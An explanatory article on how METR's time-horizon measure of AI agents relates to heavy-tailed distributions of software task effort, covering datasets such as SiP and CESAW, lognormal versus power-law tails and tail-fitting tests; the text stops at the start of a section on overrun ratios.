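# Heavy-tailed software effort and forecasts of AI agent time horizons

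## Time horizons and heavy-tailed task lengths

The time horizon of an AI agent is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it run commands, edit files and work through many steps. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Forecasters have since used its rising trend to estimate when AI could take over long pieces of technical work.

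Most software tasks take minutes or hours, but a few take weeks or months, so a small number of tasks can account for much of the total work. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are far more common than they would be under an exponential distribution, in which each additional hour of length reduces the number of remaining tasks by the same factor. The amount of work in tasks longer than a two-hour horizon depends on the tail of the distribution.

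### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured AI models on 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning, supplied seven, all rated at eight hours. To measure models from before 2023, the team wrote the remaining 66, which are single steps of a developer's work that take one to 30 seconds. In a three-second task, the agent picks the shell script from four file names. In a nine-minute task, it finds and fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. In an eight-hour task, it writes custom code for graphics processors to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

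METR then hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and times them. These "baseliners" have about five years of experience on average. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of their timed attempts, or baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. Only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, compared with 236 of 249 on the very short tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean (an average of ratios, worked through below) of the successful times. For 21 HCAST tasks, the team had no human times and used researchers' estimates.

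Agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original work and six in METR's current procedure. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, the pass mark is based on human performance. In HCAST it is the score the baseliners were aiming for, and in RE-Bench it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

For each agent the team fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 to near 0, to these results. If *t* is the length of a task, the fitted probability of success is

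p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit gives each agent a 50% time horizon, *h*, and a slope, β. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the probability of success is one half. β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. Length enters through its logarithm, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten hours to twenty. The logistic shape is a modelling choice with roots in psychometric testing, and other curves would give different probabilities for tasks much shorter or longer than h.

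Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon five times shorter, β is 0.86. The agent then has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task, a 50% chance at two hours and a 20% chance at ten hours. Its chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so it can complete some ten-hour tasks but fails a fair number of half-hour ones.

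A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of completing any one of them can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of similar length therefore vary considerably in difficulty for an AI agent, so length only roughly predicts whether it will complete a particular task.

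The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelance contractor with little prior knowledge of the project. Someone who already knew the code would need less time.

The horizons of the most capable models have grown quickly, into the range of lengths where tasks are scarcest and human times least certain. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and a doubling time of 207 days up to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that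 the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones and that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. When METR (2026) first enlarged the suite, the total rose from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

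### Averages and tails

Seven hypothetical tasks, taking 6, 15, 30, 60, 120, 240 and 600 minutes, are enough to show how skew affects an average.

The median is the middle value, 60 minutes. The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by the count, 1,071 / 7 = 153 minutes, and only two of the seven tasks take longer than that. The geometric mean is the seventh root of the product of the seven times, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result. It is also 60 minutes here, because each task longer than an hour is matched by one that is shorter by the same ratio. For example, one task takes four hours and another takes a quarter of an hour.

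If the longest task takes 40 hours instead of ten, the median stays at 60 minutes, while the geometric mean rises to 73 minutes and the arithmetic mean to 410. Changing one task out of seven nearly triples the arithmetic mean.

The arithmetic mean is the more useful summary for someone who has to staff all seven tasks, because multiplying it by seven gives the total time. In the original set, seven times the median is 420 minutes, only 39% of the total. The median describes a typical task well, which the arithmetic mean does not. The more skewed the times are, the further apart the two lie.

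The lognormal distribution is the usual first model for times like these. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows a normal distribution. This happens when many independent influences multiply, each making a job some percentage longer or shorter. The distribution is defined by its median *m*, which is also its geometric mean, and its log standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. For the seven tasks, σ is 1.48. Since e^1.48 is about 4.4, a lognormal with this σ puts roughly two thirds of tasks within a factor of 4.4 of the median, between about 14 minutes and 4.4 hours. Five of the seven tasks fall in that range.

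The mean of a lognormal follows from the median and σ:

mean = m × exp(σ²/2)

When task lengths are spread symmetrically in ratios, the mean exceeds the median, because doubling an hour adds 60 minutes and halving it removes only 30. The mean is 1.13 times the median when σ is 0.5, 1.65 times when σ is 1, and 7.4 times when σ is 2. For the seven tasks the multiplier is 3.0, and the formula gives a mean of 180 minutes, against the tasks' actual average of 153. The gap arises because the fitted curve allows for rare tasks longer than any of the seven. The average of a small sample from a skewed distribution like this one usually falls short of the true mean, because most small samples miss the rare long tasks that raise the mean most.

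The main alternative to the lognormal is the power law, or Pareto tail. Above some starting length x₀, the share of tasks longer than x is proportional to (x₀/x)^α, where α is the tail index and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Each doubling of length divides the remaining share by 2^α, whereas under a lognormal the divisor grows with length. A Pareto distribution has a finite variance only if α is above 2 and a finite mean only if α is above 1, in which case the mean is α/(α − 1) times x₀. If α is 1 or less, the average of a growing sample never settles down, because eventually a task arrives that is long enough to push it up again. A lognormal always has a finite mean and variance, however large its σ.

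A lognormal and a power-law tail can look much the same over the range where data are plentiful. For example, the lognormal with a median of one hour and a σ of 1.48 has half of its tasks above one hour. A distribution that also has half of its tasks above one hour, but follows a power law with an index of 0.92 from there on, has about the same share of tasks above ten hours as the lognormal.

| Tasks longer than | Lognormal | Power law |
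|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 100 hours | 0.10% | 0.73% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.00016% | 0.088% |

The lognormal and the power law are both heavy-tailed. An exponential distribution with the same median would put only one task in a thousand above ten hours. The two differ mainly among very long tasks. The power law has nearly eight times as many tasks above 100 hours as the lognormal, and more than 500 times as many above 1,000 hours. The lognormal has a mean of three hours, while the power law has no finite mean. Even under the power law, a record of a hundred tasks would contain, on average, less than one task over 100 hours, so nobody could reliably tell the two distributions apart from a record of that size.

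### Three distributions that are easy to confuse

The claim that software times are heavy-tailed can refer to at least three different distributions, and a σ estimated for one is no evidence about the others.

The first kind of variation in task length is across the different tasks in a body of work, such as everything a company's engineers do in a year. The share of that work an agent can do depends on this spread. An agent with a two-hour horizon and the β of 0.86 from above has a 93% chance of completing the six-minute task and a 20% chance of completing the ten-hour one. Its expected success rate averaged over the seven tasks is 61%. It drops to 32% under the hours-weighted distribution, in which each task counts in proportion to its hours, because the ten-hour task alone accounts for 56% of the hours. The agent and its success curve are the same in both calculations, so a time horizon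 can't be converted into a share of work without a distribution of task lengths.

That distribution depends partly on where one task ends and the next begins. METR requires each task to be a coherent unit that can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A company's records might instead combine forty unrelated small fixes in one ticket or spread a single hard problem over a dozen. One would have to check what each entry represents before comparing the tail in such records with a benchmark.

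The length a benchmark assigns to a task also depends on who is timed, because some people can take much longer than others on the same task. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would have predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. The same task could therefore be rated at half an hour or several hours, depending on whose time was used.

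Much of this error cancels out in trends. If every task length were too long by the same factor, every agent's horizon would be too long by that factor, and the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The error does not cancel out if it changes with task length, which could happen if METR tends to give harder tasks to stronger baseliners. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

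The overrun ratio, by contrast, is the actual time or cost of a piece of work divided by the estimate made beforehand. It measures estimation error, so it matters for planning and forecasting. Estimates can be unbiased for the typical project and still be badly wrong for the whole portfolio. Suppose five projects are each estimated at ten days and take 8, 9, 10, 13 and 40 days, giving ratios of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3 and 4.0. The median ratio is 1.0, so the estimate was exactly right for the middle project. But the mean is 1.6, and the five projects together took 80 days instead of the planned 50.

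A wide spread in one of these distributions does not require a wide spread in another. A firm whose tasks run from five minutes to five months could have interchangeable staff and perfect estimates. Another firm might do only one-week jobs and still greatly overrun its estimates on some of them. But if a company records one time for each task, and one person did each task, the records combine the spread across tasks with the spread across people. If the two are independent, their variances on the log scale add. A σ of 1.5 across tasks and 0.8 across people would then appear in the records as 1.7, which overstates how much the tasks themselves differ. That small increase in σ raises the ratio of mean to median, exp(σ²/2), from 3.1 to 4.2.

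Much of what people want from a time horizon depends on distinguishing benchmark success, the spread of task lengths, and prediction errors. A claim that horizons have doubled describes success curves on a benchmark, where task lengths are guesses or come from a handful of people's times. How much the doubling adds to the work agents can do depends on the spread of lengths across tasks, especially in the tail. If lengths are lognormal, each successive doubling brings a larger proportion of the remaining hours of work within the horizon. If they follow a power law with a finite mean, the proportion stays the same and a long remainder persists. Prediction errors, which may also have heavy tails, determine whether a forecaster can say when a given project will be within an agent's reach, or only how a large collection of projects will fare on average. Judging how far to rely on forecasts from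 time horizons requires finding out how heavy each of these tails is.

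## What records of software effort show

Measuring how heavy the tail of task lengths is requires records of the hours spent on many real tasks, which companies rarely publish. Derek Jones has collected and analysed more than 600 software engineering datasets. In *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, Jones calls most academic research on the subject "essentially fake research" because its datasets are so small, and names one person doing good work, the Norwegian researcher Magne Jørgensen.

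In a 2021 post on The Shape of Code, Jones reviewed the datasets that researchers most often use with machine learning algorithms. The NASA set has 93 rows, Desharnais has 81 and COCOMO has 63, and they date from the 1980s and 1990s. A 2012 paper tested 630 combinations of learning method, data preparation and error measure on this kind of data. For agile development, in which teams plan in short cycles, the most popular dataset had 21 rows. Sixty-three rows may be enough to estimate a rough median, but the estimate of how heavy the tail is depends on the longest tenth, which is only six rows.

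The few large datasets have a different weakness, since each comes from one company or a handful. Even ten thousand tasks from one firm are good evidence only about that firm's work and habits. Jones has said that it would take about a hundred such datasets to draw general conclusions.

### The main collections

*A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) describes 10,266 tasks that 22 developers estimated between 2004 and 2014 at Software in Partnership (SiP), which built back-office software for the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Stephen Cullum, who ran the company, gave Jones more than ten years of its task records, and they analysed them together. The developers estimated each task before starting it and recorded their hours at the end of each working day. The tasks included bug fixes, new features and in-house support, and took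 from under an hour to hundreds of hours. Most tasks (86%) had only one developer.

*The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) analyses a larger collection, which Nichols, of Carnegie Mellon University, had helped to assemble for a study of tools that check source code. The collection covers 61,817 tasks by 247 people on 45 projects from 2010 to 2017, at companies in fields such as avionics and business intelligence. All the projects used the Team Software Process, in which a team breaks a project into components and each component into phases such as design, coding, review and testing. A task is usually one person's part in one phase. People timed their work with an electronic stopwatch and left out interruptions. In the project with the most tasks, 54% of the tasks are inspections and the corrections that follow them, and about 1% are labelled as coding.

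CESAW is about a tenth of a collection that the Software Excellence Alliance released in 2026. The full collection has 679,904 tasks, according to The Shape of Code's *Detailed management data on 1,211 software projects* (2026).

The newest records cover 4,271 tasks at Kultrix, a small product studio in Lviv, Ukraine, from March 2025 to October 2026. Jones describes them in The Shape of Code's *Task implementation time with/without LLM access* (2026). The tasks took 5.6 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7 hours. Developers had access to an AI language model for about half of the tasks, and those took about half an hour less.

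Jørgensen's *Communication of software cost estimates* plots the overrun ratios of 42 projects by Norwegian software companies, using the effort the companies had thought most likely as the estimate. The ratios are skewed, with a long tail of overruns, so even a company that budgets for the median will overrun on average. The plot doesn't give project lengths in hours, so it is evidence about prediction errors but not about how long projects are.

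### Calendar time and effort

Public issue trackers, the systems in which software teams list bugs and planned work, hold many more tasks than any of these collections, but most record dates and no hours. *Jira Task Dataset for Agile Project Analysis and Completion Date Prediction* (Awan and Asghar, 2025), for example, contains the creation and resolution dates of tasks from software houses. One exception is *JOSSE* (2022), a University of Glasgow dataset of issues from the Apache, JBoss and Spring open-source projects. It records the actual effort for every issue and an expert's estimate for 19% of them.

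The time an issue stays open includes nights, weekends, other work and waiting. In one example from Nichols, a person worked on a CESAW item for 81 minutes one day and 131 minutes the next, so about three and a half hours of effort took two calendar days. People on these projects typically spent 10 to 20 hours a week on tracked tasks, and Nichols found that calendar duration was only weakly correlated with effort.

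Waiting alone can produce a heavy tail. At SiP, developers started 89% of tasks on the day they estimated them, but some of the others waited for months. In The Shape of Code's *Task backlog waiting times are power laws* (2022), Jones found that the number of tasks was roughly inversely proportional to the waiting time, so about a tenth as many tasks waited 50 days as waited five. In the largest CESAW project, the number of tasks still in progress a given number of days after they began also fell as a power law. The stopwatch times, however, fitted a sum of two exponentials, which has a much lighter tail. A heavy tail in how long bugs stay open is therefore poor evidence of a heavy tail in the time spent fixing them.

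The times at which programmers save their changes also measure effort poorly. *The standard coder* (2019) treats the gap between two saved versions as a very noisy measure of coding time, and uses a statistical model of each developer's habits to estimate how much of that gap was spent coding.

### How many hours are in the longest tasks

Jones and Cullum's paper on SiP and Jones and Nichols's paper on CESAW contain fitted equations and plots instead of tables of percentiles, but their results allow a rough estimate of how widely task lengths vary. In SiP, estimated time accounts for about 70% of the variance in the logarithm of actual time. In a 2022 post on The Shape of Code, Jones found that about two thirds of actual times were within a factor of two of the estimated time. If the errors are roughly normal in logarithms, two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation, which is therefore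 about 0.7, the natural logarithm of two. The unexplained variance is then about 0.49. Since this is about 30% of the total variance, the total is about 1.6 and σ is about 1.3. In CESAW, estimated time accounts for 52% of the variance and the typical error is nearly a factor of three, so the same calculation gives a σ of about 1.5.

If task lengths are lognormal, σ determines the share of work in the longest tasks. The longest tenth of tasks begins 1.28 standard deviations above the median on the log scale. Weighting each task by its hours shifts this distribution up by σ standard deviations without changing its shape. With a σ of 1.28, the median hour of work therefore falls where the longest tenth begins, so those tasks contain half of all hours.

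For Kultrix, the mean and standard deviation limit how long the longest tenth can be, whatever the shape of the distribution. The mean of that tenth can be at most three standard deviations above the overall mean, or 13.7 hours, in which case the longest tenth would make up 24% of the total.

| Records | What one task usually is | σ | Mean divided by median | Share of hours in longest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
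| SiP | A client's request, or part of one | 1.3 | 2.3 | About 50% |
| CESAW | One person's part in one phase | 1.5 | 3 | About 60% |
| Kultrix | A piece of work of up to about a day | | | At most 24% |

The first two shares assume a lognormal distribution and could be off by a fair amount if the real tail is heavier or lighter. The SiP estimates give some idea of the concentration without that assumption. In Jones and Cullum's figures for repeated estimates, the five most common values (half an hour, one, two, three and seven hours) cover about 5,100 tasks, half of the total, and add up to about 13,000 estimated hours. Developers estimated 35 hours, the length of the company's working week, more than 300 times. Those tasks are only about 3% of the total but add up to at least 10,500 estimated hours.

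Even tasks that looked small could take a very long time. In a January 2026 post on The Shape of Code, Jones analyzed the 1,525 SiP tasks estimated at one hour. According to the records, 44% took exactly an hour, 26% took less and 30% took more. The mean was 1.6 hours, so the 30% that ran over must account for more than half of the total hours. The standard deviation was 7.1 hours, which is only possible if at least one task took more than 30 hours. Jones and Cullum had earlier reported a mean of 1.4 hours for one-hour estimates. The difference is about 300 hours across 1,525 tasks, and a different treatment of a few very long records could explain it.

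### Estimates and actual times

In both of the large datasets, actual time grows more slowly than the estimate. The equation for SiP, in hours, is

actual = 1.1 × estimate^0.87

Tasks estimated at half an hour typically take 36 minutes, and tasks estimated at 35 hours typically take 24 hours. Estimated and typical actual times are equal at about two hours, so shorter tasks tend to take longer than estimated and longer tasks tend to take less time. For CESAW, the typical actual time in minutes is 1.5 times the estimate raised to the power 0.85, so the two are equal at about 15 minutes. In The Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2021* (2021), Jones gives an exponent of 0.9, plus or minus 0.05, for most projects in the available data. The Shape of Code's *another nail for the coffin of past effort estimation research* (2021) reports a similar pattern for program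 size, with an exponent of 0.72 for estimated against actual lines of code in 2,692 tasks.

Developers seem to underestimate small jobs and overestimate big ones, but the method of fitting may produce much of this pattern. Ordinary regression treats the estimate as exact. Estimates contain random error, though, and the largest ones include more than their share of tasks that someone happened to rate too high. The actual times for the largest estimates will therefore tend to be lower than estimated, even if nobody is biased. Jones gauged the size of the random error from an experiment in which seven people unknowingly estimated the same six tasks twice. Allowing for error of that size raised the SiP exponent from 0.87 to between 1.03 and 1.07, as Jones reported in a 2024 post on The Shape of Code. An exponent of 1 would mean that actual times grow in proportion to estimates, so the correction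 removes the pattern, though it relies on data from only seven people. The uncorrected equation is still the right one for a manager who has an estimate and wants to know the likely time.

Jones and Cullum also fitted the median time taken directly and found that it matched the estimate at every size, but the spread grew with size. By their equations, the middle half of tasks estimated at one hour took 0.8 to 1.1 hours, and the middle half of those estimated at 35 hours took 16 to 55 hours.

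Across all task sizes, 37% of 8,252 SiP estimates were exactly right, 30% were too low and 33% were too high. About 95% of actual times were within a factor of four of the estimate. CESAW times vary more, with 95% between 0.1 and 6.5 times the estimate. Developers elsewhere have estimated more accurately. *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, by Jørgensen and Sjøberg, uses 145 tasks from an earlier study, and its percentiles imply that 90% of them took between 57% and 151% of the estimated effort.

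Some of the exact matches come from rounding. Six values account for 54% of SiP estimates, with peaks at whole working days of seven hours, and very few developers estimated six hours. They rounded their actual times too. For estimates of a few hours, about 90% of the recorded times fall on a quarter of an hour, as Jones noted in a 2023 post on The Shape of Code. SiP's software sent alerts if a developer had not accounted for seven hours by the end of the day, which must have encouraged people to adjust their recorded times to reach that total. The CESAW times, recorded with stopwatches, show much less rounding, although Jones found that people stopped work exactly on the hour 1 time in 40, when chance alone would give 1 in 60. He found no peaks at round numbers for 144 developers whose programming software had logged their activity to the second. Rounding to a quarter of an hour makes five-minute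 tasks hard to measure but hardly changes the recorded time for a 40-hour task, so it has little effect on the tail.

Individuals tend to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate. On the inspection tasks in the largest CESAW project, the relative accuracy of estimates varied between people by a factor of more than ten. At SiP, Cullum recognised one persistent overestimator as a very cautious junior in a first programming job. Two persistent underestimators worked in client management and sales, where nobody reviewed their estimates. A manager who knows about a person's stable bias can correct for it by multiplying that person's estimates by a fixed factor, but cannot correct random error this way.

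Practice seems to improve estimates very little. When Jones added the number of a developer's previous estimates to the equations, the fit did not improve for CESAW, and the gain for SiP was not noticeable. Jones suggests that developers put their effort into learning to do the work faster. Cullum saw some learning in the same records. Accuracy improved in the first five years, when clients followed the work closely, but later estimates were set safely high and nobody objected. Better information before estimating may help more than practice. Kultrix's estimates are unusually accurate, and Oleksandr Padura, who runs the studio, credits the clickable prototype that its developers build and show to the client before they estimate.

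Estimates are also often ambiguous. Jørgensen had 423 developers estimate four tasks and then asked what they had meant by the numbers. Of these, 37% meant the effort needed if they met no problems or no major ones, 27% meant the most likely effort, and only 5% meant a figure they were as likely to exceed as not. An overrun ratio above 1 may therefore result from ordinary problems that the estimator left out on purpose.

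### How recording practice shapes the tail

Managers usually split a job they expect to be large before anyone starts recording time on it. At SiP, a big request from a client first went into the system as a placeholder with a rough estimate. If the client wanted the work, developers cancelled the placeholder and created a set of smaller tasks. A large task could appear in the records at its full length only if the client approved it without splitting it, which happened occasionally.

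The Team Software Process deliberately splits work into small tasks. Nichols advised teams to finish two to four tasks per person per week, out of about 16 hours of direct work, which implies four to eight hours per task. A component that took a couple of weeks would become separate tasks for design, design review, design inspection, coding, code review, code inspection and testing. The full Software Excellence Alliance collection averages 8.4 tasks per component. In a comment on The Shape of Code, Nichols wrote that if the phases were added back together, far fewer tasks would be much shorter than four hours.

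Splitting long jobs into smaller tasks can completely remove the tail from a team's records. Suppose a team has nine jobs of eight hours and one of 80. The longest tenth of the jobs holds 80 of the 152 hours, or 53%. If the manager splits the 80-hour job into ten equal parts, the records show the same work as 19 tasks of eight hours each, and the longest tenth holds 10% of the hours.

Long tasks also go missing from the records when people give up on them. Of the SiP tasks, 166 had been cancelled and 1,848 were still in progress when Cullum extracted the data. The CESAW files leave out tasks on which nobody logged any time, and Nichols suspects that teams dropped many of the tasks with very low actual times partway through. A task abandoned after three hours looks like a three-hour task, although finishing it would have taken longer. This censoring probably hides long tasks more than short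 ones, because people have more time to change their minds during a long task.

Other recording habits make separate pieces of work look like one long task. One SiP developer kept routine tasks open and added hours to them, and one task estimated at 14 hours ended up with 112.64. In CESAW, a few actual times are around 100 times the estimate. Nichols thinks some of these may be catch-all entries for miscellaneous work and others bugs that were very hard to find, but the two can't be told apart from the numbers alone. Analysts also affect the tail when they choose which records to keep. Many Kultrix tasks from before mid-June 2025 had more than 15 hours logged. Jones attributed this to developers still learning to record their time, and excluded that period. That explanation may well be right, but the exclusion also removes most of the tail, which is one reason the Kultrix times look so even.

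Tasks in a tracker also differ from tasks in a benchmark. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, whereas SiP developers worked on a familiar system and could speak in person to the user who had requested a change. SiP's records also include holiday bookings. An inspection in CESAW can only be understood alongside code that someone else has just written, and it has a separate entry for each participant.

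The difference matters most for long work. If a 40-hour component appears in the records as eight five-hour tasks, the person doing the later tasks usually relies on what the team learned in the earlier ones. An agent that can complete a self-contained five-hour task might manage each of the eight if somebody prepared it properly, but still fail at the whole component. Under METR's rule that a task should be a coherent unit, the component would often count as one 40-hour task. CESAW labels every task with its component, so it should be possible to sum the hours for each component and measure the tail again at that level. This would take some care, because one "component" in the files contains 7,143 tasks.

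## Lognormal or power law

The SiP and CESAW records give a σ of about 1.3 to 1.5, which describes the spread of ordinary tasks well enough. This σ is weak evidence about the longest tasks, because two distributions can have the same σ and very different tails. One can choose between a lognormal and a power law by considering which the process behind long tasks would produce, or by fitting both to the longest cases on record. For software, neither approach is enough to decide on its own.

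### What produces each shape

*A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* (Mitzenmacher, 2001) shows that very similar processes can produce either distribution.

A quantity tends towards a lognormal distribution when many independent influences multiply it. If unclear requirements make a task 50% longer, good tests make it 20% shorter and an unfamiliar library doubles it, together they multiply its length by 1.5 × 0.8 × 2, or 2.4. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent influences tends towards a normal distribution if none dominates, so the length tends towards a lognormal.

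Adding a minimum value to this process gives a power law. Mitzenmacher's example is a 1953 model of incomes by the economist Champernowne. In each period, a person's income doubles with probability one third or halves with probability two thirds. Incomes tend towards a lognormal if they can fall without limit, but with a minimum income they settle into a power law with a tail index of 1. Half as many people then earn at least £200,000 as earn at least £100,000. This model suits quantities that keep changing for a long time, which most single tasks do not.

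Stopping the multiplication at a random time also gives a power law, which is easier to imagine in software. A developer fixing a bug may find a second problem underneath it and a third under that, with some chance of finishing at each stage. If every task went through the same large number of stages, the lengths would be close to lognormal. If the number varies at random, a few tasks go through many more stages than the rest and form a heavier tail. Mitzenmacher credits Reed with the correct form of the resulting distribution, the double Pareto, which follows one power law for small values and another for large ones.

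In the simplest version, where influences are as likely to shorten a task as to lengthen it, the tail index is √2/σ. SiP's σ of 1.3 would give a tail index of 1.09 and a mean 6.5 times the median, whereas a lognormal with the same σ has a mean only 2.3 times the median. CESAW's σ of 1.5 would give a tail index of 0.94 and an infinite mean, so we can't determine from σ alone whether the mean is finite.

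Pooling different kinds of work can have a similar effect. Each kind may be lognormal with its own σ, but nearly all the extreme values come from the kinds with the largest σ. The combined records therefore have a heavier tail than a single lognormal with the same overall spread. Montroll and Shlesinger showed in the 1980s that one such mixture has a lognormal body and a power-law tail. However, a mixture of only a few lognormals has a finite mean and resembles a power law only over a limited range.

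Rework can also spread from one part of a system to others. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) simulated projects with 300 components, each estimated at one unit. In every run, one random component overran by up to 280 units, and so did every component connected to it and the components connected to those, all by the same amount. About half had no onward connections, so an overrun there could at most roughly double the project's cost. One had 75, and an overrun there could multiply the cost by 70 or more. Over 5,000 runs, the costs fitted a power law with a tail index of 1.5, but only above 28.7 times the estimate. The simulation shows that cascades can create a heavy tail, but it isn't evidence that real projects work this way, because the team took the limit of 280 from its own data and assumed that overruns pass on in full.

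### Why the two look alike

People often look for a power law by plotting the share of tasks longer than *x* against *x*, with both axes logarithmic. A power law appears as a straight line whose steepness is the tail index. A lognormal appears as a curve that steepens to the right, and its steepness at any point is a local tail index. The table compares the earlier lognormal, with a median of one hour and a σ of 1.48, to a power law with the same share of tasks above ten hours.

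| Task length | Local tail index, lognormal | Local tail index, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 10 hours | 1.34 | 0.92 |
| 100 hours | 2.29 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 hours | 3.29 | 0.92 |

The lognormal's local index rises by roughly 2.3/σ² with each tenfold increase in length, or about 1 here. A wider lognormal bends less, so with a σ of 3 the index rises by only about 0.25 per tenfold increase. Mitzenmacher notes that such a curve can look straight over several factors of ten.

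Effort records rarely cover enough of the tail to show the bend. The longest SiP tasks are at most about 100 times as long as a working day, and very few tasks come close to that length. Even in a record of 1,000 tasks, the lognormal in the table predicts only one above 100 hours, while the power law predicts seven. An analyst who doesn't know σ in advance could match those seven with a wider lognormal.

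### Testing a tail

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) plots samples of 100 values from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three look roughly straight. Instead of judging by the plot, it recommends a formal test that has since become standard.

A power law usually holds only above some starting value, so the analyst first chooses a threshold, x₀. The analyst tries each observed value as the threshold, fits a power law to everything above it, and measures the largest gap between the fitted and actual cumulative distributions. The best threshold is the one that makes this gap smallest. A threshold that is too low includes data that don't follow the power law, and one that is too high discards data that do.

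For a given threshold, the analyst estimates the tail index by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. If *n* observations lie above x₀, the estimate is

α = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x₀)

Suppose the threshold is eight hours and five tasks took longer than that: 9, 11, 15, 24 and 60 hours. The logarithms of their ratios to eight hours add up to 4.18, so the estimated index is 5/4.18, or 1.20. Its standard error is about α/√n, or 0.54. Five tasks are therefore far too few to show whether the index is above 1 and the mean finite. (Clauset and colleagues quote the exponent of the probability density, which is one more than the tail index.)

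This formula gives an index even for data that don't follow a power law, so the next step is to check the fit. The analyst generates a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law, repeats the whole procedure on each, and calculates the share that lie further from their own fitted curve than the real data do from theirs. This share is the p-value, and Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if it is 10% or less. A higher p-value means only that a power law is compatible with the data.

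Finally, the analyst compares the power law with other distributions, using the same threshold for each. To compare it with the lognormal, the analyst divides the fitted power-law density by the fitted lognormal density at each observation and adds up the logarithms of these ratios. A positive total favours the power law and a negative total favours the lognormal, but only if the total is far from zero compared with the variation expected from chance.

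Clauset and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 50 tail observations for estimating the index when the threshold is known. In their simulations, finding the threshold took about 1,000. With samples of 100 or fewer, the goodness-of-fit test typically failed to reject a power law even when the data came from a lognormal or an exponential. By this standard, the academic datasets of 63 and 93 projects are too small to tell a power law from a lognormal. SiP's 10,266 tasks would be just enough if a power law covered the longest tenth of them, but too few if it covered a smaller share.

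Some processes need even more data. In a June 2026 post on The Shape of Code, Jones simulated how long tasks wait in a queue, for 100 projects with 1,000 tasks each. The fitted exponents varied widely, even though the process was the same in every project. They agreed to one decimal place only with more than 100,000 tasks.

Even with good data, it is often impossible to tell a lognormal from a power law. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets that others had described as power laws, including city populations and solar flares. They rejected the power law for seven and found it truly convincing for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. They could rule out the lognormal only for the sizes of web downloads. A power law with a cut-off, which falls away exponentially at the far end, fit nine of the data sets clearly better than a pure one. The choice makes little difference within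 the range of the data, but Clauset and colleagues warn that it can enormously change forecasts of rarer and larger events.

Source code files are one of the few things in software that researchers can count in large enough numbers to tell a lognormal from a power law. Herraiz, German and Hassan measured about 1.36 million files in a release of Debian, a free operating system. The sizes followed a lognormal up to about 1,070 lines and a power law with a tail index of 1.73 above that, a combination called a double Pareto. The pattern held in five of the seven main programming languages, all but Shell and Perl. The large files were only a few per cent of the total but held about 40% of the code. The lognormal fitted to the body implies an average of 187 lines per file, but the actual average was 231, so the lognormal alone would have missed about a fifth of the code. A lognormal can therefore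 describe nearly every item and still give a total that is clearly too low, although this example measures lines of code rather than hours of work.

### Opposite tails from similar task records

Two analyses of overrun ratios for software tasks agree closely about typical tasks and disagree completely about extreme ones.

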